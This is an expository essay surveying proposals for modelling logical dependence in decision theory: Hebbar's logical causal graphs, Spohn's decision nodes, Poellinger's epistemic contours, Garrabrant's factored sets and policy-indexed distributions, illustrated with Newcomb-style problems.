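The supposition that a decision function returns "two-box" can be read in similar ways. It could mean that the function has an exception for this one input, so a predictor who runs it gets a different answer, or that only the function's name has changed, so her forecast stays the same.

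*Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests a way around the problem. Supposing that the function returns an output it doesn't return leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows, including 0 = 1. An agent could therefore find and discard the "contaminated" suppositions, in which 0 = 1 is provable, leaving only the output that the function really returns. The essay presents this as speculative and says it probably won't work. The obstacles it lists include FDT's lack of formal axioms and the fact that failing to prove a supposition consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent.

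A more basic difficulty is that the procedure determines what a function returns but does not evaluate whether that output is the best one. If the function returns "two-box", the supposition of one-boxing is contaminated, and two-boxing remains. An agent still needs a way to compare the options before she knows which one she will take.

### Arrows from patterns of independence

Hebbar's approach avoids asking which function a system computes. He thinks some logical facts cause others, and that this causation has a definite direction. The fact that the agent's algorithm one-boxes causes the predictor to fill the box, not the other way around. He also gives a purely mathematical example of one fact causing another. Exactly two pairs of positive powers of 3 and 5 are 2 apart (3 and 5, and 25 and 27). It is natural to say that there are two such pairs partly because 27 − 25 = 2, but odd to say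 that 27 − 25 = 2 because there are two such pairs.

Hebbar proposes to define these arrows by conditional independence. Independence can reveal an arrow's direction, as in a collider, where two arrows point into the same variable. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% probability that the agent's algorithm one-boxes (A) and, independently, a 20% probability that the predictor has orders to fill the box today regardless of the forecast (R). The box is full (F) if either is true, which has a probability of 60%. If the observer learns that the box is full, her probability for A rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. If she then learns that the predictor has these orders, it falls back to 50%, because the orders already explain the full box.

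So A and R are independent at first and become dependent once she knows F. Among graphs of these three facts alone, only A → F ← R fits, because a chain or fork through F would show the opposite pattern. If she looked only at A and F, she would see a correlation that fits an arrow in either direction.

This test shows that F doesn't cause A, but not that A causes F. Smoking, cancer and asbestos would pass the same test in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. To rule out a hidden common cause, the observer needs a fact that influences A and could affect F only through A. For smoking, the price of cigarettes is such a fact. Someone who smokes when cigarettes are expensive is more likely to have the lesion, so among smokers the price carries information about cancer. If there were no lesion and smoking caused the cancer, the price would carry no information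 about cancer once the observer knew who smoked.

For an algorithm, the equivalent of the price might be whether some lemma it considers is true. If the predictor works out the algorithm's exact output, an observer who already knows that output learns nothing more about the box from the lemma. If the predictor looks only at the lemma, the lemma is a common cause of the output and the forecast, and surgery on the output doesn't change the box. By this definition, a predictor who goes by nationality is in the same class as the lesion, as Demski's suggestion implies, and a predictor who proves theorems about the agent can depend on her program without running it.

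### Probabilities for facts the agent already knows

The method works only for facts the agent is uncertain about. If she is certain that her algorithm one-boxes and that the box is full, she gives both facts a probability of 1. Facts with probability 1 are independent of everything, so she can't find any arrows between them. Hebbar makes three suggestions.

One option is to take the probabilities from the agent's own model of the world. Any agent with limited computing power has to act before working out everything that follows from what she knows, so her model must already contain joint probabilities for logical facts. If she knows too much, she needs to return to an earlier state of her model or erase some of the arguments she has seen. Hebbar has no specific method for this, though he thinks there might be "janky ways to do it in practice".

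Another approach is to use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them step by step as it proves more theorems. The agent can go back to the probabilities from a step when the relevant facts were still uncertain. At an early step, these may not yet reflect any connection between the predictor's simulation and the agent's program, so the two outputs look independent. They look independent again at a late step, because both have been proved by then. The useful steps lie in between, but different ones could show different patterns of dependence, and Hebbar doesn't give a rule for choosing among them.

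His remaining suggestion doesn't require ignorance at all. The Kolmogorov complexity K(X) of a string X is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y),

which is the length saved by printing them together. Ordinary causal inference already has links to this idea. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) interprets a causal graph as the minimal description that fits the observed data, and connects this to Kolmogorov complexity. Hebbar adapts it to mathematics by replacing programs with proofs. Two facts are dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes less work than proving each separately.

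Yudkowsky's calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune show how this might work. Suppose it takes 100 lines to prove that 678 × 987 = 669186, and another 20 to prove that a given calculator will display the product. Separate proofs of what the two calculators display take 120 lines each, or 240 in total. A joint proof needs the multiplication only once, so it takes 140 lines and saves 100. If the product is given as a premise, each separate proof takes 20 lines and the joint proof takes 40, so nothing is saved. The displays are therefore dependent, but independent given the product, as they should be if the product is their common cause. An observer who already knows the product can still do this calculation.

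People are often confident about mathematical claims that nobody has proved, so Hebbar would extend the measure from proofs to heuristic arguments. He would still want to check that the resulting graphs match his intuitions. A commenter objected that shared structure can show only positive dependence. A proof of two facts together need be at most a few words longer than their separate proofs combined. Probabilities, however, can also show that one fact makes another less likely.

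The method can still find arrows despite this objection, because it only needs to establish whether two facts are dependent. But an agent also needs the tables that go with the arrows. For example, a contrary predictor might fill the box only if she expects two-boxing. Arguments about her forecast and about an ordinary predictor's forecast both have to establish what the agent's algorithm does, so each might share the same amount of structure with an argument about the algorithm. The agent should two-box with the contrary predictor and one-box with the ordinary one, but the amount of shared structure doesn't distinguish the two cases.

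### Surgery when the agent has seen the result

Once the agent has a graph, she needs a rule for supposing that a logical fact is different. Hebbar works out such a rule using Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a dying agent only if the driver predicts that the agent will pay on reaching town. Rescue is worth 1,000 units of utility, and paying costs 1. In the graph, the logical fact "my algorithm pays" has an arrow into the driver's prediction, which determines whether the agent gets to town. The same fact also determines whether the agent pays once there.

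An agent in town who is deciding whether to pay can already see something downstream of her own decision. This can't happen in an ordinary causal graph, because the effects of an act lie in its future. A causal agent therefore gets the same answer whether she keeps or discards what she knows about downstream variables. For a logical graph, the choice matters, and so does the choice of whether to cut the arrows into the node she is setting. With a driver who is right 99% of the time, the four combinations give these values for paying and refusing:

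| | Keep the observation "I am in town" | Forget everything downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Pay 999, refuse 1,000 | Pay 989.01, refuse 10 |
| Keep the incoming arrows | Pay 999, refuse 1,000 | Pay 989.01, refuse 10 |

An agent who keeps the observation knows she has already been rescued, so paying only costs her a unit. If she forgets it, paying is worth 0.99 × 999 and refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000. The bottom-left cell is ordinary EDT. The agent pays because she forgets the observation. Also cutting the incoming arrows makes no difference in this problem, because nothing upstream of her algorithm matters.

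Hebbar is unsure whether to cut the incoming arrows. He thinks the two forgetting operators disagree about a logical version of XOR blackmail. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of dying. If she keeps the incoming arrows, burning the money is evidence that she won't die soon, so she burns it. If she cuts them, she keeps her $10.

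That verdict depends on where the graph puts the statement she proved. A statement that exactly one of two things will happen looks like a common effect of both. If the graph shows it that way, both operators discard it, and she keeps the money under either one. The same happens in ordinary XOR blackmail, where the letter is downstream of her decision. Hebbar also suspects that the logical version could never arise, since it is hard to see how anyone would deduce such a statement if burning the money had no logical influence on dying.

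Forgetting doesn't help when the unwelcome fact isn't downstream of the agent's decision. Suppose someone asks her for $100 because a distant digit of π turned out to be odd. If it had been even, he would have given her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay in the odd case. Before anyone calculated the digit, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But her algorithm has no influence on π, so her operator doesn't erase the digit, and she refuses. Hebbar calls this kind of problem logical counterfactual mugging, and says that his version of FDT pays only with a separate commitment to earlier policies.

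Commitments could also explain why the hitchhiker pays. Schmied proposes that people commit now, in general, to acting in whatever ways it would have been good to precommit to. Someone who has done this pays the driver, and explaining why requires no logical arrows. Hebbar thinks the right theory should also recommend the right act for the right reason, so it matters to him whether the agent pays because of a logical counterfactual or because of an earlier commitment. He is very uncertain whether his intuitions favour logical causes or evidence.

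His full recipe adds that the agent should never update on observations. The Sleeping Beauty problem shows why. A sleeper wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't tell the wakings apart. One common rule gives more probability to possibilities that contain more wakings, so on waking she gives tails a probability of 2/3. If she can bet at every waking and treats her choice as settling both bets under tails, she counts the second waking again and bets at odds of (2/3 × 2) to (1/3 × 1), or 4 to 1. The correct odds are 2 to 1, because the coin is fair and she bets twice under tails. EDT and FDT both give an agent credit for her copies' choices, so Hebbar expects both to make this mistake if they update.

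He still lets the agent update on logical arguments to some extent, and admits that this draws an "arbitrary and ugly" boundary between thinking an argument through and reading the answer off a machine. An agent who follows the recipe may learn 678 × 987 by working it out in her head, but not by looking at a calculator. The boundary also affects the graph, because she tests its arrows against her probabilities for logical facts, and those probabilities now depend on which side of the boundary each piece of evidence falls on.

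### Graphs that fit equally well

Patterns of independence usually fit more than one graph, as with A and F on their own. For physical variables, an experiment can show which way the arrow runs, but for logical facts the agent has only the independences.

Hebbar acknowledges this. He replies that independence rules are the only part of causality he cares about, and that someone who thinks two such graphs make different claims has a view closer to CDT. This doesn't fit well with his own operator. To use the operator, the agent has to know which arrows to cut and which facts to forget, and both depend on the direction of the arrows. The graphs A → F and F → A have the same independences but lead to different advice. With A → F, supposing that her algorithm one-boxes makes the box full. With F → A, she cuts the arrow, the box stays as it was, and she takes both boxes.

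His other answer is that real causal graphs contain many variables, so if X doesn't cause Y, some other variable will probably show that it doesn't. The predictor's orders and the lemma did this in the example above. This answer is plausible for imperfect predictors, whose forecasts depend on many things besides the agent.

This method doesn't work for exact copies. Suppose an agent is certain that her program and her twin's return the same output, even before she knows what it is. Once she knows either output, she knows the other, so further facts can't add anything. The independences are then consistent with an arrow from her output to her twin's, an arrow in the reverse direction, or a common cause of both outputs. She should cooperate according to the first graph and defect according to the other two, because in those graphs setting her own output doesn't change her twin's.

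She could merge the two outputs into one node and cooperate, but the independences don't require this either. Hebbar's recipe starts with an intuitive guess at the logical graph, which the agent revises only if the independences contradict it. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, they contradict none of these graphs, so whether she cooperates depends on her initial guess. Hebbar says a proper formalisation would not need the guess.

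## Ways to draw the dependence without logical causes

An agent that can't find the arrows of a logical graph could try to do without them. Updateless EDT conditions on the decision rule instead, but it then abstains from smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Other proposals still use some form of intervention, but replace the logical arrow with an earlier mental event, an undirected link, a factorisation of the possible outcomes, or a separate distribution for each policy.

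### The decision as an earlier event

Spohn (2012), who had defended two-boxing since 1976, argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that a causal decision theorist should one-box. He relies heavily on Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day, which a brain scanner will check. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours, and the payment doesn't depend on whether she drinks it. If she decides at noon, the scan is already over and she has no reason to drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and her drinking. The money is worth a few hours of illness, so she should decide to drink.

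Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way. He adds a node D* for the agent's decision situation, which consists of her beliefs, her desires and the intention they lead to. Arrows run from D* to the act D and to the prediction P. All causation runs forwards in time, because the agent has already decided when the predictor examines her.

The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn a similar graph but defended two-boxing. In his version, an unknown factor X influences both D* and the prediction. The agent knows her own decision situation, so her act tells her nothing more about X or the prediction. Spohn instead makes D* the common cause of the act and the prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, Spohn agrees that a person may as well smoke. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, she should neither smoke nor want to.

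To compare acts, Spohn removes D* from the graph in two steps:

1. He deletes D*, draws arrows from each of its parents to each of its children, and draws an arrow from the act to each of its other children.
2. He deletes every arrow into the act.

In Newcomb's problem, this creates a new arrow D → P, which points backwards in time. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow" and says it represents the deleted common cause, not backward causation. The agent then applies the ordinary causal formula. She one-boxes because do(D) now changes the forecast.

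The direction of the shadow arrow determines whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes. An arrow from the prediction to the act would match the order of events, but the second step would delete it and the agent would two-box. Spohn argues that the arrow must run from the act to the prediction, whichever comes first, because the timing of D*'s other effects shouldn't matter. A causal theorist can reply that surgery on an act is meant to remove this kind of correlation.

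The agent's knowledge of herself causes two further difficulties. First, Spohn requires her to be certain which decision situation she is in, and this situation is itself a decision model, so the model would contain itself. He avoids this by letting the value of D* be the smaller model that remains after the two steps. FDT deals with the same problem by giving a node a name that describes the whole model. Second, if she is certain of D*, her act is no evidence about the prediction, as Eells argued. Spohn therefore drops this certainty, and every probability that follows from it, before she compares her options.

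D* resembles the mechanism variable D̃, but its value includes the agent's reasons, while the value of D̃ is a map from observations to acts. Two people who one-box for different reasons can therefore have the same decision rule but be in different decision situations. D̃ has one object-level child and affects a forecast only through the forecast's mechanism, whereas D* can have arrows into an act, a forecast and a scanner reading. Also unlike D̃, D* is a mental event that happens at a particular time.

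The date matters because D̃₀, the rule when the predictor examines the agent, is separate from D̃₁, the rule when she chooses. Spohn doesn't allow both in one graph, because each act has exactly one decision node as a parent and, in his view, an agent who expects to decide again has not yet decided. But someone may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as she may have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. If she was not committed, her decision comes too late to affect the prediction, and by his own method she should two-box.

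In *Concrete Causation*, Poellinger (2012) objects that Spohn adds a predisposition that isn't in Nozick's story and turns deciding into discovering what one was already inclined to do. He also asks what the shadow arrow represents, and argues that if it represents a common cause that the agent may not cut, she is only observing how values go together, which is evidential reasoning.

Spohn's method still distinguishes causes from correlations, so this last objection goes too far. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion causes cancer and the decision does not, so the method adds no arrow from smoking to cancer, and the agent smokes. The method also adds no arrow between twins in separate rooms, because neither twin's decision causes the other's. Their shared source code is upstream of both decisions, so the agent defects. Updateless CDT gives the same verdicts in both problems.

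The method has more trouble with Transparent Newcomb. The agent's decision has to come before the forecast to influence it, but her act should also depend on whether she sees a full box. Spohn allows arrows into an act only from a decision node, so what she sees can't affect the act directly, and it comes too late to affect the decision. A single early decision can represent "always one-box" but not "one-box only if full". Spohn also discusses strategies with several decision nodes, where an agent may either settle a whole course of action at once or leave some choices for later. He writes that he doesn't know the general rule for choosing among these strategies and thinks nobody does.

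### Links that an intervention does not cut

Poellinger instead adds a second kind of edge to Pearl's graphs. This edge, called an epistemic contour, is an undirected link between two variables that determine each other's values through a one-to-one function. He intends it for non-causal relations, such as synonyms, currency conversions, and mathematical dependencies. For example, the share of a country's soil under concrete determines the share still open, but neither causes the other.

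An intervention cuts arrows but leaves contours in place. Suppose arrows run from X₁ and X₂ to X₃, a contour joins X₃ and X₄, and an arrow runs from X₄ to Y. Intervening on X₃ cuts the arrows from X₁ and X₂, but the contour still fixes X₄, which affects Y. If X₄ had causes of its own, the intervention would cut those arrows too, because one can't set X₃ while something else is setting X₄. One also can't set both variables to values that conflict with the contour.

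In Poellinger's graph of Newcomb's problem, a contour joins the agent's act to the prediction. Arrows run from the prediction to the preparation of the boxes, and from both the act and the preparation to the payoff. If the agent sets her act to "one-box", she cuts the arrow from her earlier deliberation, but the prediction still matches her act, so the opaque box is full. She gets $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. In this graph her act is not a cause of the prediction, but it counts as a cause of the earlier preparation of the boxes. Poellinger accepts this because he treats causal graphs as ways of organising knowledge, though he admits that this reading would not survive physical scrutiny.

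Contours work well for twins. In Poellinger's Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects serve a month each if both stay silent and three months each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a year. A contour between their choices represents each prisoner's confidence that the other thinks the same way. Either prisoner can imagine staying silent and infer that the other does too. MacDermott and colleagues had to start their arrow from one twin, but a contour has no direction, so one graph works for both prisoners.

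A graph with contours must still be free of cycles. Poellinger tests this by merging all the variables that contours connect and checking that the remaining arrows form no loop. His graph of Newcomb's problem passes, but Transparent Newcomb fails because one arrow runs from the merged node for act and prediction to the contents of the box, and another runs back. As before, the repair is to give the agent's response to a full box its own node and link the prediction to that node instead of to her act.

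The main drawback of contours is that they give up the Markov assumption, which in Pearl's deterministic models means that each variable gets its value from its parents and its own independent noise. A variable with a contour can also get its value from the variable at the other end of the link, and the two values may conflict. In one of Poellinger's examples, Z₁ is the smaller of two inputs, Z₂ is the larger of two other inputs, and a contour requires Z₁ and Z₂ to be equal. Each input is independently 0 or 1. If one of Z₂'s inputs is 1 and the other three inputs are 0, Z₁ should be 0 and Z₂ should be 1, which the contour forbids.

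Poellinger resolves such conflicts by assigning each variable a default value. If 0 is the default for every input, the unusual input explains what happened, so Z₂ is 1. The contour then sets Z₁ to 1 as well, and the modeller deletes the arrows into Z₁. If unusual inputs on both sides give conflicting values, the graph is useless for that case. The modeller therefore needs to know which values are normal as well as what causes what.

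Contours also have to be exact, so a contour can't link the agent's act to the final forecast of a predictor who is right 99% of the time. It can instead link the act to a perfect image of the act, with the errors placed in the arrow from that image to the boxes. This gives the usual expected payoffs of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The contour itself is harder to justify. No one can change the open soil without changing the sealed soil, but someone could grab the agent's hand after the forecast and make her take both boxes without changing the forecast. The contour excludes this possibility, and so assumes the connection that causal theorists deny.

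### Factoring the possible outcomes

Spohn and Poellinger both start from a given list of variables. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, points out that Pearl's methods do too, and that a badly chosen list can distort the whole analysis, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. He starts instead with a finite set of possible outcomes and treats every way of sorting them into groups as a variable.

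A factorisation is a set of non-constant variables, called factors, such that choosing one value for each picks out exactly one outcome. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Two variables whose histories share no factors are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent.

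Take four outcomes of Newcomb's problem, given by the agent's rule R (one-box or two-box) and the forecast P. A third variable, M, records whether the forecast matches the rule. Any two of these variables determine the third, so there are three ways to factor the outcomes into two variables:

| Factors | Order in time |
|---|---|
| R and P | The rule and the forecast both come before the match |
| R and M | The rule comes before the forecast |
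| P and M | The forecast comes before the rule |

A fourth factorisation has a single factor that distinguishes all four outcomes. It fits any data and gives no information about the order.

Data can distinguish among the other three. Suppose that 90% of people one-box and the predictor predicts each kind of person correctly 99% of the time. M is then independent of R. M isn't independent of P, because 99.9% of forecasts of one-boxing are right but only 91.7% of forecasts of two-boxing are. R and P are also dependent. Only the factorisation into R and M fits, so the rule comes before the forecast. A Bayesian network containing only R and P would fit with an arrow in either direction. The method depends on the population, however. If exactly half of people one-box, M is independent of both R and P, and the data no longer show which comes first.

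Garrabrant also defines the chimera function, which makes a new outcome by taking the values of some factors from one outcome and the rest from another. He uses it in proofs, but it can also serve as a kind of surgery. When we replace only the rule of a one-boxer whose forecast is correct, the result depends on the choice of factors. If the factors are R and M, the forecast stays correct, so it changes to "two-box" and her payoff falls from $1,000,000 to $1,000. If the factors are R and P, the forecast stays at "one-box" and her payoff rises to $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's dispute with causal theorists about dominance was over whether to hold the match or the forecast fixed, and here the data favour holding the match fixed.

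This isn't yet a good argument for one-boxing, because by the same calculation, people shouldn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem. If the lesion alone determines who smokes, "smokes" and "has the lesion" sort the outcomes in the same way, so they are the same variable, and that variable comes before cancer. They are separate variables only if the outcomes include people who smoke without the lesion or have it and don't smoke. The outputs of twins whose programs always agree are also a single variable under this method. Neither output comes first, and nobody can change one without changing the other.

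Factored sets have a clearer advantage when one variable is a less detailed version of another. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) explains why causal graphs are poorly suited to such pairs. Let X be a list of readings, Y their average, and Z the average plus some independent noise. Once Y is known, X gives no further information about Z. Y also adds nothing once X is known, because it can be calculated from X. But Z depends on X and Y taken together. No graph has open and blocked paths that match all three facts. The same problem arises with the temperature of a gas and the energies of its particles.

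In a factored set, whatever determines a detailed variable also determines any coarser version of it. The coarse version can therefore come earlier but never later. This offers a way to put an agent's decision before a forecast and her physical act after it. Suppose there are three factors with two values each:

- C is whether she one-boxes or two-boxes.
- E is whether the forecast is correct.
- G is whether her grip is firm or weak.

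The history of her choice is {C}. The forecast depends on C and E, so its history is {C, E}. Her exact movement depends on C, E and G, because a full box is heavier to lift, so its history is {C, E, G}. Her choice therefore comes before the forecast, and the forecast before her movement, even though the choice is only a coarse description of the movement. A graph that derived the choice from the movement would have a loop, from choice to forecast to movement and back to choice.

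The example shows that this order is consistent, but the order results from making C a factor. A causal theorist could propose other factors, such as the states of the agent's brain before the predictor arrived, and would then ask whether the agent's present choice has a separate causal history.

Modellers lose little by switching, since Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space with the same independences. But there can be many factorisations to search, with 1,681 for a set of eight outcomes and more than 13 million for a set of twelve. A set with a prime number of outcomes has only one factorisation, which has a single factor. This happens with a perfect predictor, where only two of the four outcomes above are possible and the rule and the forecast become the same variable. To find more structure in such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues let the observed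 outcomes depend on a larger set of hidden ones.

### One distribution for each policy

One can also do without graphs and factors. For each policy π, let ν_π be a probability distribution over outcomes that describes what would happen if the agent followed π. Each ν_π must give probability 1 to the set of outcomes where the agent acts as π requires. The agent then chooses the policy whose distribution has the highest expected utility. FDT, CDT and other theories can all use this formula and differ only in their distributions.

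A problem is formally causal if, for any two policies π and σ, the distributions ν_π and ν_σ give the same probability to every event in which the agent's behaviour is consistent with both policies. For example, if two policies differ only in how the agent responds to a full box, that difference shouldn't affect how often she finds an empty one.

Transparent Newcomb isn't formally causal, because the probability of finding an empty box and one-boxing depends on what the agent would do if the box were full. This outcome is consistent with both "always one-box" and "one-box only if empty", but its probability is 0.01 under the first policy and 0.99 under the second. XOR blackmail isn't formally causal either. Both people who would pay and people who would refuse could, consistently with their policies, have no scandal and receive no letter, but this never happens to the first group and happens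 99.6% of the time to the second.

The original Newcomb's problem and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma both pass the test trivially, because in each problem no outcome is consistent with both of the agent's options. "Formally causal" therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary causal theorist would accept the distributions.

A weaker condition, pseudocausality, requires ν_σ and ν_π to be the same whenever σ would act exactly as π does in every situation that has a positive probability under π. This means that nothing can depend on how the agent would respond to situations that never arise. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor violates this condition. Someone who always two-boxes always finds an empty box. Someone whose policy is "one-box only if full" would also two-box on seeing an empty box, but would find a full one. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the person who always two-boxes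 sometimes finds a full box. The two policies then differ in a situation that can arise, so the condition holds.

This formalism is updateless because it ranks whole policies and never conditions on an observation. But the modeler has to supply the distributions. For twins, ν_cooperate could be a distribution in which the other twin also cooperates, or one in which the other twin cooperates with some fixed probability q. Both choices satisfy every condition above, but they lead to opposite recommendations.

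### What each approach needs

None of the four approaches needs arrows between mathematical facts, but each needs something else in their place:

| Approach | Replacement for the logical arrow | Twins | Choosing a response to each observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spohn | A decision that precedes the forecast | Defect | Not with a single early decision |
| Poellinger | A contour supplied by the modeller | Cooperate | With a separate node for each response |
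| Garrabrant | Shared factors | One variable, so their acts change together | If the outcomes specify whole rules |
| A distribution for each policy | The distributions themselves | Depends on the distributions | Built in |

They also differ in what an experiment could show. Spohn's arrows are physical, so one could test them by assigning decision rules before or after the forecast, as with D̃₀ and D̃₁. Such a test wouldn't show whether someone who first considers the problem while standing in front of the boxes was already committed.

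Poellinger's contours are harder to learn, since a perfect correlation could also arise because one variable causes the other or because they share a common cause. His criterion for a contour is that setting either variable always changes the other. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter who forced people's choices by grabbing their hands after the forecast would find that the criterion fails, because the forecast would not change.

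The distributions ν_π are easiest to estimate when the agent faces the same problem many times. If she follows one policy throughout and the predictor examines it each time, the results are samples from ν_π. With a twin, the samples depend on whether the twin tries the same policies at the same time. Editing the shared source code would make the twin do so, but tampering with one copy would not.

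Garrabrant designed factored sets for learning from data using independences, without experiments. For mathematical facts, they face the same difficulty as Hebbar's proposal, which also relies on independence. An agent who has worked out what her program and her twin's program return is left with a single possible outcome. A set with one outcome has only an empty factorisation, in which no variable comes before any other.
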